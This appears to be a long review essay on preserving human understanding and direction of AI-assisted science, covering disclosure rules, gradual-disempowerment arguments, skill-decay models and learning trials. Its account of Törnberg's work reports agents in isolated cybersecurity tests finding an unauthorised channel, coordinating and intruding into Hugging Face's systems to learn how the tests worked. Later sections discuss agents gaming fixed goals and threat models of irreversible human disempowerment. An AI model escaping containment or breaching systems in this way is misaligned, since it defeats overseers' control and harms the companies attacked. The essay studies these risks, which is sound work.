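- Labelling: a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified results, and institutions give credit for it as research.
- Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that affect the direction of research.

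Labelling seems to take little effort and to be fairly easy to enforce, since anyone can ask authors to explain a result they claim to understand. Dependence on unexplained results is harder to police. If one result rests on a second, which rests on a third that nobody understands, whoever wrote the first may never hear of the third. The rules also set no limit on unexplained work, so each field would decide how much it can accept.

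The urgent-need track is an exemption for cases where research should proceed without human understanding, for example by leaving investigation and interpretation entirely to AI because a faster result would save many lives. Society doesn't need the exemption to use a finding before anyone understands it, as it can with a drug that has passed clinical trials. Heidari and Mohseni set four conditions for the exemption: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically, they must disclose the decision, and the results must get priority for later explanation.

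People are supposed to direct the research throughout, but it is hard to see how they could keep every part of that role. Part of it is deciding what a finding means for people, and an AI that interprets a drug trial alone has already made some of those decisions, such as whether a side effect is serious enough to mention. A democratic decision could also take longer than an emergency allows, unless people have agreed on a procedure beforehand.

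### Five objections

The obvious objection is that if AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, patients would die while scientists took the time to follow its work. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what may enter the scientific record as understood, and does not stop anyone from using a treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. This reply answers much of the objection, because patients would not have to wait for a treatment to be explained, but they might still have to wait for the research that finds it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that resources used to explain results that already work cannot go toward finding new ones, and they do not say how much delay they would accept for the sake of understanding. Their urgent-need track seems better suited to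 a pandemic than to heart disease, which kills many people every year but does not count as an emergency.

Another objection is that scientists have always trusted work they can't follow, as when a biologist relies on a statistician, so relying on an AI may be nothing new. The reply is that the statistician understands the method, and the biologist can question the statistician and hold them responsible. This reply is strong when no person understands the AI's result. It is weaker when the AI can explain the result to anyone who asks, because the only difference left is that the statistician has a reputation to lose. Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so the reply will persuade only those who agree that science aims at something more.

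One objection is that the scientific community should perhaps admit AI systems, so that anything they understood would count as something the community understood. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human ends, and that if only machines understood the world, people would have power over it that they could not correct. The first point is close to true by definition, since the principle already specifies human understanding, so their argument depends on the second. They concede that if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them membership, and the wider community would have to decide how to share the direction of research with them.

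An AI might also know human values perfectly and choose better questions than any committee. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an AI that can predict an election with certainty. Its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The analogy is convincing for large public priorities, such as how much to spend on dementia. It has little bearing on which enzyme a laboratory should study next, and Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate many such routine choices. They also admit that scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from those affected. An AI that consulted 100,000 patients could be more democratic than the grant panel it advised, and they would welcome it as an adviser.

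Finally, scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists could not work out the theory behind their instruments themselves, and hardly anyone does by hand the calculations that statistical software now does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past the understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, and that scientists still judged the results. Mathematicians came to accept the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map) partly because people had designed its overall strategy. AI, by contrast, can take over both a task and its checking, leaving no one who understands either. This difference is plausible, but the argument can't settle whether such losses are happening, which is a question about people's skills. Heidari and Mohseni also grant that understanding comes in degrees, so the disagreement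 becomes one about how much loss a field can tolerate.

### Leaving the methods to AI

Other writers would delegate much more. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes that people set collective goals and acceptable risks, while AI agents choose the hypotheses and methods and coordinate among themselves. A public body would fund a goal, such as a cheaper malaria vaccine, instead of mainly funding researchers with planned projects. It would reward independently validated progress, however the agents achieved it.

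Törnberg begins with a case in which agents acquired goals nobody had given them. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked. Törnberg concludes that aligning each agent separately is not enough, because the rules governing their interactions also shape what they do together.

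His rules for AI research come mostly from the study of human institutions. Operators would have to earn the right to publish by having their agents review other work. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, since copies of one model tend to make the same errors. An identifiable person or organisation would be accountable for each agent, and anyone could appeal an editorial decision.

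These rules would probably do more for the reliability of AI research than for human direction of it. Törnberg acknowledges that fixed goals can lead agents to pursue whatever earns the reward, and he calls for ways to revise the goals. But someone has to notice that a goal needs revising, which is hard for people who see mostly validated results. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that implements five of his seven principles, but the five features he lists do not include human direction. He presents the principles as hypotheses and wants to test them by running matched populations of agents under different rules. He says these experiments could show whether agents keep to a goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate.

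Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, take a position between his and that of Heidari and Mohseni. They want "AI scientists", systems of cooperating agents that propose, criticise and test hypotheses, but only within reformed institutions. Some of them built a prototype called Denario, which in one demonstration identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", which are physically impossible solutions.

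Jimenez and colleagues argue that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", meaning extensions and combinations of existing knowledge, and that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers do only this. People would decide which possibilities matter, invent new ways of framing a field, and take responsibility for where it goes. This division depends partly on AI being unable to invent good new frames. If that changed, people would be left with responsibility and understanding, for reasons much like those Heidari and Mohseni give. Jimenez and colleagues also worry that people may become less able to do their part, because scientists who hand the mental struggle to AI may lose the patience with uncertainty that original ideas come from.

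Jimenez and colleagues propose, among other things, that papers come with software that lets others rerun the whole analysis, that funders support unusual methods, and that a person give explicit, logged authorisation before an AI starts a physical experiment or does anything irreversible. They say that nobody yet knows what an effective approval system looks like in a working laboratory. A logged approval doesn't prove that the person understood the experiment.

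### Losing direction without deciding to

These proposals assume that scientists and institutions can choose how much to delegate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition may take that choice away. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve people because people influence them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. That need gives them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes, for example, can't neglect them for long.

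AI could gradually remove institutions' dependence on people. A company that replaces an expensive human decision with a cheaper and better AI decision gains an advantage, and its rivals have to follow. Each step makes sense to the people who take it. As institutions need people less, votes and purchases also have less influence, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

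Competition between laboratories could work in the same way. Suppose the scientists in one laboratory study every AI analysis before they approve the next, and publish three papers a year. A rival laboratory lets the AI continue by itself and publishes 30. If funders count papers, the first laboratory must change how it works or lose funding, even though nobody decided that scientists should stop understanding their work. Heidari and Mohseni recommend changing the rewards by judging researchers on a few chosen works, giving credit for mentoring and limiting how many papers each author can submit. Citing Kulveit and colleagues, they admit that these recommendations are not sufficient, partly because the companies that build AI are not bound by scientific norms in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI's scientific output to be understandable to people. The difficulty with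 both remedies is that a country or company that ignores them may get results sooner.

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that the convincing versions of the argument either need AI that fails to pursue human interests or end with power in the hands of a few people. He argues that, by default, people would still own the capital and could tax whatever AI earned. He adds that political leaders and heads of AI companies with truthful AI advisers would see their own disempowerment coming and have strong reason to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

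Ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in the rates. But English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I was beheaded after fighting a civil war over it. In research, Davidson's version with a few powerful owners seems the more likely danger. Humans would still direct research, but they might be the companies that supply the AI, whose design choices, Heidari and Mohseni warn, can make some questions easier to pursue than others. Most scientists and the public would then have no control over research, even though it was still literally under human direction.

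Davidson also argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with help from AI, but this works only if they can see it developing. A laboratory's output can keep rising while its scientists lose the ability to judge the work, and nobody will notice unless somebody tests the scientists without the AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of human disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. They show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas in the past people have organised against new technologies, regulated them or refused to use them. He borrows the image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. His own list of social mechanisms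 includes lock-in and attachment to AI, which could make disempowerment harder to reverse.

Resistance would need some source of power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of corporation for AI agents, finds it in politics, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets a condition on such protection, for an AI that does not care about people. Institutions protect people only while the AI's dependence on them (D) and the cost of conflict to the AI (C) together exceed the share of resources that people need (S):

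D + C > S

Suppose S is 10, D is 6 and C is 7. The institutions hold because D + C is 13, which is more than S. If the AI learns to manage almost without people and D falls to 1, the total drops to 8 and the protection fails, even though no law has changed. This conclusion assumes that the AI does not care about people, and would not follow if it did.

A loss of human direction over research need not be permanent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI or temporary delegation alone does not qualify. A field that has left its analysis to AI for ten years could take it back if enough people still knew how to do it, or could relearn it in time, and if someone would pay for the slower work. The legal right to switch the AI off would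 not be enough by itself.

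## Mathematical models of delegation and skill

Whether a field could resume its own analysis after ten years of delegating it to AI depends on how fast people lose skill, how fast they regain it, and who is left to teach them. Mathematical models can't supply those rates, but they show when a series of individually sensible decisions to delegate leaves people unable to direct or check the work.

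### A worked illustration

A very simple model follows one person's unaided skill, S, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be the share of the work that the person delegates to AI, r the speed at which practice builds skill, and d the speed at which skill fades. Then:

dS/dt = r(1 − a)(1 − S) − d·S

The left side is the change in skill per year. The first term on the right is learning, which comes only from the work the person still does (1 − a) and slows as there is less left to learn (1 − S). The second term is forgetting. The values r = 0.5 and d = 0.1 a year are illustrative and were not measured.

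Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

S = r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + d)

Someone who delegates nothing settles at a skill level of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Someone who delegates 90 per cent of the work settles at 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. If checking the AI's work requires a skill level of at least 0.6, then r(1 − a) must be at least 0.15, so a person can permanently delegate at most 70 per cent of the work.

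Skill declines slowly. A person who suddenly switches from delegating nothing to delegating 90 per cent has a skill of 0.33 + 0.5e^(−0.15t) after t years, and falls below 0.6 only after about four years. They lose less than 0.01 in the first month, but save time from the first day. An experiment lasting a few months would find that they could still check the work well.

Recovery is faster with these numbers. Someone who has dropped to 0.33 and goes back to doing everything themselves passes 0.6 again in about 15 months. But a newcomer who starts at zero and always delegates 90 per cent never gets beyond 0.33, and because their skill never falls, there is no decline for anyone to notice. A newcomer who first trains without AI, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend, reaches 0.6 in about two years but starts to fall below it as soon as they delegate 90 per cent.

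### Two abilities and a machine

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, replace the single skill with two abilities that support each other. Fluid intelligence (X) is the ability to reason in new situations, and crystallised intelligence (Y) is the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Without AI, they change as follows:

dX/dt = μx + βx·X + γxy·Y

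dY/dt = μy + βy·Y + γyx·X

The μ terms are constant inputs. The β terms are negative, so each ability fades in proportion to its level. The γ terms are positive, because reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and knowledge helps them reason. Jolakoski and colleagues chose parameter values to fit an illustrative life course on an IQ-type scale, in which reasoning falls from 100 at age 20 to 88 at age 60 and knowledge rises from 100 to 105. With βx = −0.244, βy = −0.155, γxy = 0.125 and γyx = 0.161, reasoning settles at about 87.7 and knowledge at about 104.5, and both return to these levels after a small disturbance.

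The third variable, Z, is the capability of AI. It rises quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on human ability, since people supply some of what AI learns from:

ε·dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z/Zmax), where Zmax = K + κx·X + κy·Y

Here ε is a very small number, which makes AI change much faster than people do, and K is the part of the ceiling that doesn't depend on people. AI then changes each β and γ by an amount ω·H, where ω is the largest change it could cause, for better or worse, and:

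H = R⁴ / (R⁴ + 1), where R = Z/C

C combines the two human scores, so R compares AI with people. H is close to 0 when AI is much weaker than people, 0.5 when they are equal, and close to 1 when AI is far stronger. Jolakoski and colleagues used AI test scores published in 2025 to estimate R at 0.54 and H at 0.08, though today's models would score higher.

Suppose AI weakens reasoning, perhaps because people exercise it less, but also helps them turn reasoning into knowledge. Let n be the strength of the harm, as a fraction of βx, and p the strength of the help, as a fraction of γyx. There are three possible outcomes:

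- If p is less than n, reasoning and knowledge both end up lower than without AI.
- If p is between n and 1.89n, knowledge ends up higher but reasoning lower.
- If p is more than 1.89n, both end up higher, because the extra knowledge more than makes up for the harm to reasoning.

With n at 0.5, for example, a p of 0.25 lowers reasoning by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1, while a p of 1.2 raises reasoning by 2.3 and knowledge by 12.2. In this model, the balance between AI's good and bad effects determines whether people gain or lose. More capable AI makes the gains and losses larger but does not move the boundaries between the outcomes.

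The model also has a tipping point: if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears and both abilities keep falling. This is partly because R measures AI relative to people, so AI's effect on people gets stronger as they get worse. The collapse can begin once ω for that contribution reaches −1.23 times the contribution's normal strength. But the threshold could be anywhere from −0.89 to −1.87 times, depending on how much of people's knowledge comes from the constant input μy, which can't be determined from data on ageing.

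This tipping point is hard to take seriously as a forecast. In the main example, it comes when average scores are 51 for reasoning and 33 for knowledge, and Jolakoski and colleagues treat scores below 40 as too low to interpret. Under other settings, the abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle, but only if AI makes people's knowledge harmful to their reasoning.

Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of values for ω rather than estimating it, and they know of no record that follows people's abilities over many years of AI use. The model also has no variable for how much anyone uses AI, so a scientist can't use it to decide how much to delegate. And a person might lose the ability to check a particular analysis without losing general reasoning ability.

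### Shared knowledge that nobody has a reason to maintain

Neither model explains why people would delegate too much. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Its model assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people work on their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets working software, but explaining the bug publicly mostly helps other programmers.

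AI agents in the model give advice about the particular case. People respond sensibly by making less effort, and each of them is better off that day. But they also add less to the shared stock. If G is the precision of general knowledge, E what people's effort adds to it, and s how much the world changes from one period to the next, then:

1/G(next) = 1/(G + E) + s

Suppose s is 0.1 and the stock of general knowledge, G, is 5. If people's effort adds 5 each period, G rises to 10 and then returns to 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI leads people to add only 2, G falls to about 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.6. In the full model it falls further, because knowledge of a case is worth less to people with little general knowledge, so they make even less effort.

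How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock settles at a lower level but does not collapse at any finite level of AI accuracy. If it is above 4, general knowledge always disappears in the long run once AI accuracy passes a certain level. Below that level, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough.

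An elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that a 10 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about a third. That seems plausible for volunteers answering questions on a programming forum, but less so for doctors, whose profession requires years of study whatever AI can do. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medical training, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the elasticity for any group.

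More accurate AI advice can leave people worse off even without a collapse. Long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to some level (which can be zero) and then falls, even where the elasticity is below 4. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that adds noise to the advice. The regulator would suppress the advice completely until general knowledge recovered, then cap its accuracy. This would be hard to defend to a patient who gets worse advice today for the sake of future patients. In the basic model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, and it doesn't require making the AI worse.

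The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it for fields where a computer can check AI's output, such as formal proof. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice about particular cases still reduces it. They also let AI help people pool what they know, and their result holds only if this help does not grow too quickly as AI becomes more accurate. In the model, general knowledge includes any information that improves decisions, so it could include a proof that a computer has verified but no person understands. The model may therefore miss some of the loss of human understanding that matters for directing research.

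Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding an older generation would change the model's conclusions about stability. This is a fair objection, since people who learned before AI could preserve knowledge and teach it, but only if they have someone to teach.

### Paying for training with routine work

Junior staff often learn by doing the routine work that AI now does. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model workers who need experience of junior tasks before they can do senior ones. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask why seniors would keep training juniors. A junior usually can't pay for training upfront or make a binding promise to pay later, so they pay by working for less than their output is worth. If AI does that work almost for free, Rayo said in Kellogg Insight's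 *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which makes training more worthwhile. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio of the first to the second is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could end the training arrangement.

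A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid and can leave at any time with what they have learned, so the senior has to hold back some knowledge to give the junior a reason to stay. If people discount future income at a rate i per year, the junior stays as long as their output grows at rate i until it reaches the expert level, Y. Training that lasts T years is then worth Y·T·e^(−iT) to the senior. This is highest when T = 1/i, which means the junior starts at Y/e, about 37 per cent of an expert's output. If AI alone produces less than that, it doesn't affect the training. If it produces more, a junior at that level is no use to the senior, so training has to start at a higher level and end sooner.

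For example, suppose a novice who barely outperforms AI produces £50,000 of work a year and an expert using AI produces £200,000. The ratio is 4. If better AI raises these figures to £100,000 and £250,000, the ratio drops to 2.5. Everyone produces more, but the firm may no longer find training worthwhile. The firm could pay for the training itself, but Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* points out that a rival can then hire the trained person for a higher salary.

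The argument applies less directly to science, where public grants pay for much doctoral training, so a funder can keep paying for students whose routine work is no longer needed. Still, a professor who once needed three students to run analyses may choose to supervise only one.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that training can get worse even if no novice loses a job. In his model, novices pick up the unwritten skills of the expert they work for, and later become equally skilled experts. Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and an expert needs four novices to run a project. Only the best quarter of experts can have a team, so every novice learns from one of them. If AI takes over half the novices' work, each expert needs only two, and the best half of experts have teams. Every novice still has a job and output rises immediately,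 but half the novices now learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to lead a team. The best methods therefore spread more slowly, and long-run growth falls.

Novices would pay to work for the best experts if they could, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a lender can't seize their skills. The most they can do is work for free. The result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects, since an expert who runs two projects with two novices each is again teaching four people.

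Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence is mostly weaker employment among junior workers in jobs exposed to AI and anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms. He cites better evidence that mentors matter, from a study of a Fortune 500 company in which younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Nobody has yet tracked whether AI changes which experts young people learn from.

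### What is measured and what is guessed

Researchers have measured parts of these models, but not the quantities that determine their results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that found both losses and gains in what people can do without AI. These experiments had at most about 1,000 participants and covered particular settings, and none gives a general value for how fast a working scientist forgets (d) or for the skill needed to check an AI's analysis.

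The conclusions are very sensitive to both. In the worked illustration, the smallest share of work a person has to keep is:

1 − a = (d/r) × S_min / (1 − S_min)

Here S_min is the skill that checking requires. With the original numbers, the minimum share of work people must do themselves is 0.2 × 1.5, or 30 per cent. If skill fades half as fast, the share is 15 per cent. If checking takes a skill of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the share rises to 80 per cent, and little delegation is safe. S_min could well rise over time, since better AI makes subtler mistakes.

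The result can also reverse if AI explains its methods and gives feedback, because people may then learn more from the work they still do. If this tripled r from 0.5 to 1.5, someone who delegates 90 per cent of their work would stay above 0.6.

Checking may itself build skill. Suppose an hour spent reading and testing the AI's work teaches a fraction c of what an hour of doing that work would. The learning term then becomes 1 − a + c·a instead of 1 − a. A person who delegates 90 per cent stays above 0.6 if c is at least 0.22, and one who delegates everything needs a c of at least 0.3. So a scientist who works through the AI's reasoning and looks for errors in it might keep the necessary skill without doing any of the original analysis, but c is zero for one who approves the output without reading it.

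## Experiments on what people can do after the AI is removed

Researchers can test whether delegating work reduces people's skill by having people work with an AI and then testing them without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did this with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help in the middle phase scored lower later, when they worked alone. People who never asked for help scored higher later than in the middle phase, because practice had improved their skill. The middle-phase scores alone would therefore have overstated the first group's skill and understated the second's.

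Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do after a delay and in new conditions. Fan points out that either can improve without the other. A pupil who copies out worked solutions performs perfectly but may learn far less than one who struggles through half the problems. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for methods that make practice go worse but memory last longer, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it, spreading practice over several days, mixing topics, and attempting an answer before seeing the right one.

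An AI that answers immediately removes most of these difficulties, which is a specific reason to expect harm. But it can also explain a confusing point in several different ways on request, at any hour, which no textbook does. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger, and the trials have produced conflicting results.

### Engineers learning a new library

In the trial most relevant to oversight, Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 software engineers completed two short programming tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. One task was to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the other was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write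 the complete, correct code on request. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That gap is 17 percentage points, but the paper reports 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 points. In standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores spread), the gap was d = 0.738. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer without AI would beat about 77 per cent of the AI group. The estimate is rough because the study had only 52 people, and the data would fit a true gap anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

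The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions. Engineers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to fix them themselves. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio handles functions that run in the background, which the quiz also covered. The gap is a problem for oversight because a person who checks AI-written code mostly needs to see where it is wrong and why.

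The AI saved the engineers little time, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Those who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance. But it did help people finish, as everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and found six patterns among the AI users.

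| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
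| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. So the whole loss seems to come from people who let the AI do the thinking. But the highest average comes from only two people, and all 24 chose their own way of working, so we can't conclude from the table that how they worked caused their scores.

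### A plain chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without aids. During practice, some classes had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others had a tutor based on the same model with instructions to give hints but not answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

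The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, compared with no AI. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no detectable effect on the exam. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the marks behind these percentages, here out of 100:

| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
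| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The exam loss of 17 per cent is therefore a relative fall, equal to 5.4 percentage points or about 0.2 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin's figure of 17 is in percentage points, equal to a relative fall of about 25 per cent. The engineers' loss was about three times as large in percentage points, though people often quote the two figures as if they were the same result.

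Pupils used the plain chatbot mainly to get answers, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time, but its logical errors on a practice problem made little difference to how much worse pupils did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from pupils using the chatbot as a crutch, rather than from its errors misleading them.

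The hint-giving tutor is the best-known remedy for this problem, but the trial doesn't show that the hints were the reason it worked. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, so it was more accurate than the plain chatbot as well as less likely to give away answers. The tutor also only prevented a loss, since pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores with it did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook, and a loss of up to three marks still can't be ruled out. Staff were also in the room to stop pupils from opening other websites, but at home a pupil who doesn't want a hint can get the answer from another chatbot.

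The pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, though they hadn't. A worker who feels as capable as ever after a year of delegating to AI may also be wrong.

### Giving up and forgetting

People might do worse without AI because they have lost skill or because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Participants worked on problems either alone or with a GPT-5-based assistant that had been given the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

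In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the final problems, against 74 per cent for the others (d = −0.45). The comparison was unfair because Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and the assistant helped weak participants reach three. In the second experiment, also on fractions, they fixed this flaw by testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent (d = −0.20). In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 against 89 per cent (d = −0.42). Summaries often give about −0.42 as the result of the whole study, but it comes from the reading experiment, which had 168 people. The second experiment had a better design and 585 people, and its effect was about half as large.

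People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment the difference could be due to chance. Even if they would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in scores in each of the three experiments. Participants earned no more for correct answers, so skipping didn't reduce their pay. A scientist whose career depends on an analysis might not give up so easily. The rest of the gap is harder to attribute to motivation, though people can also try less hard without skipping.

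Unlike Liu and colleagues, who tested people immediately, Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested students after a delay. He randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent right, compared with 68.5 per cent for the others (d = 0.68). Few other trials have waited long enough to provide evidence about lasting knowledge. However, the reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable, despite the random assignment.

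### Trials in which people learned more

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI while studying raised later unaided test scores among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile.

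A week later, about half of the gain in percentage points remained. Students from the AI group scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 50 per cent. A difference this large would appear by chance about seven times in 100, so it is less certain than the immediate gain. But it is better evidence in one respect, because nobody broke the rules in the second session. During the first test, students in the AI group broke the rules more often than the others, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session the students also wrote another essay, without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this too could be chance.

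The AI seems to have helped by freeing time for study. Students who had the AI spent less of their 35 minutes writing and more reading and searching. Licklider hoped computers would do something similar for scientists.

These students may have gained while the engineers lost partly because they had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers. Shen and Tamkin paid the engineers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. People may be more likely to use AI to learn when learning is their goal than when they want to finish a task. This doesn't explain the Turkish pupils' results, since their exam marks counted towards their grades, but it probably matters for research, where scientists are usually trying to get a result.

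The students also had no useful way to leave early, so the AI saved them no time. Outside a laboratory, many people would take the essay and stop working. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't claim that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. They cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary-school students, in which the exam losses linked to AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as those students.

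AI produced a much larger gain when it gave feedback on people's work instead of doing it for them. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. This is strong evidence that AI can build skill, but the trial reversed the proposed division of labour by having the AI check work that people did. A laboratory could copy this by having junior scientists do an analysis before an AI reviews it, though it would lose much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

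Experience may also affect who benefits. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and then tested them without it. Only the senior lawyers did better unaided after using it. Perhaps they knew enough to recognise what was good in the AI's drafts and remember it. If that is right, AI could widen the gap between people who trained before it arrived and people who did not. It would also support Heidari and Mohseni's advice that researchers become competent first and delegate later.

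Other studies found small gains or no lasting effect:

- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm once adults lost the AI, and those with less education kept a modest part of their gain.
- *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* found higher initial quiz scores with ChatGPT than with the institution's own materials, but no difference in what students retained.
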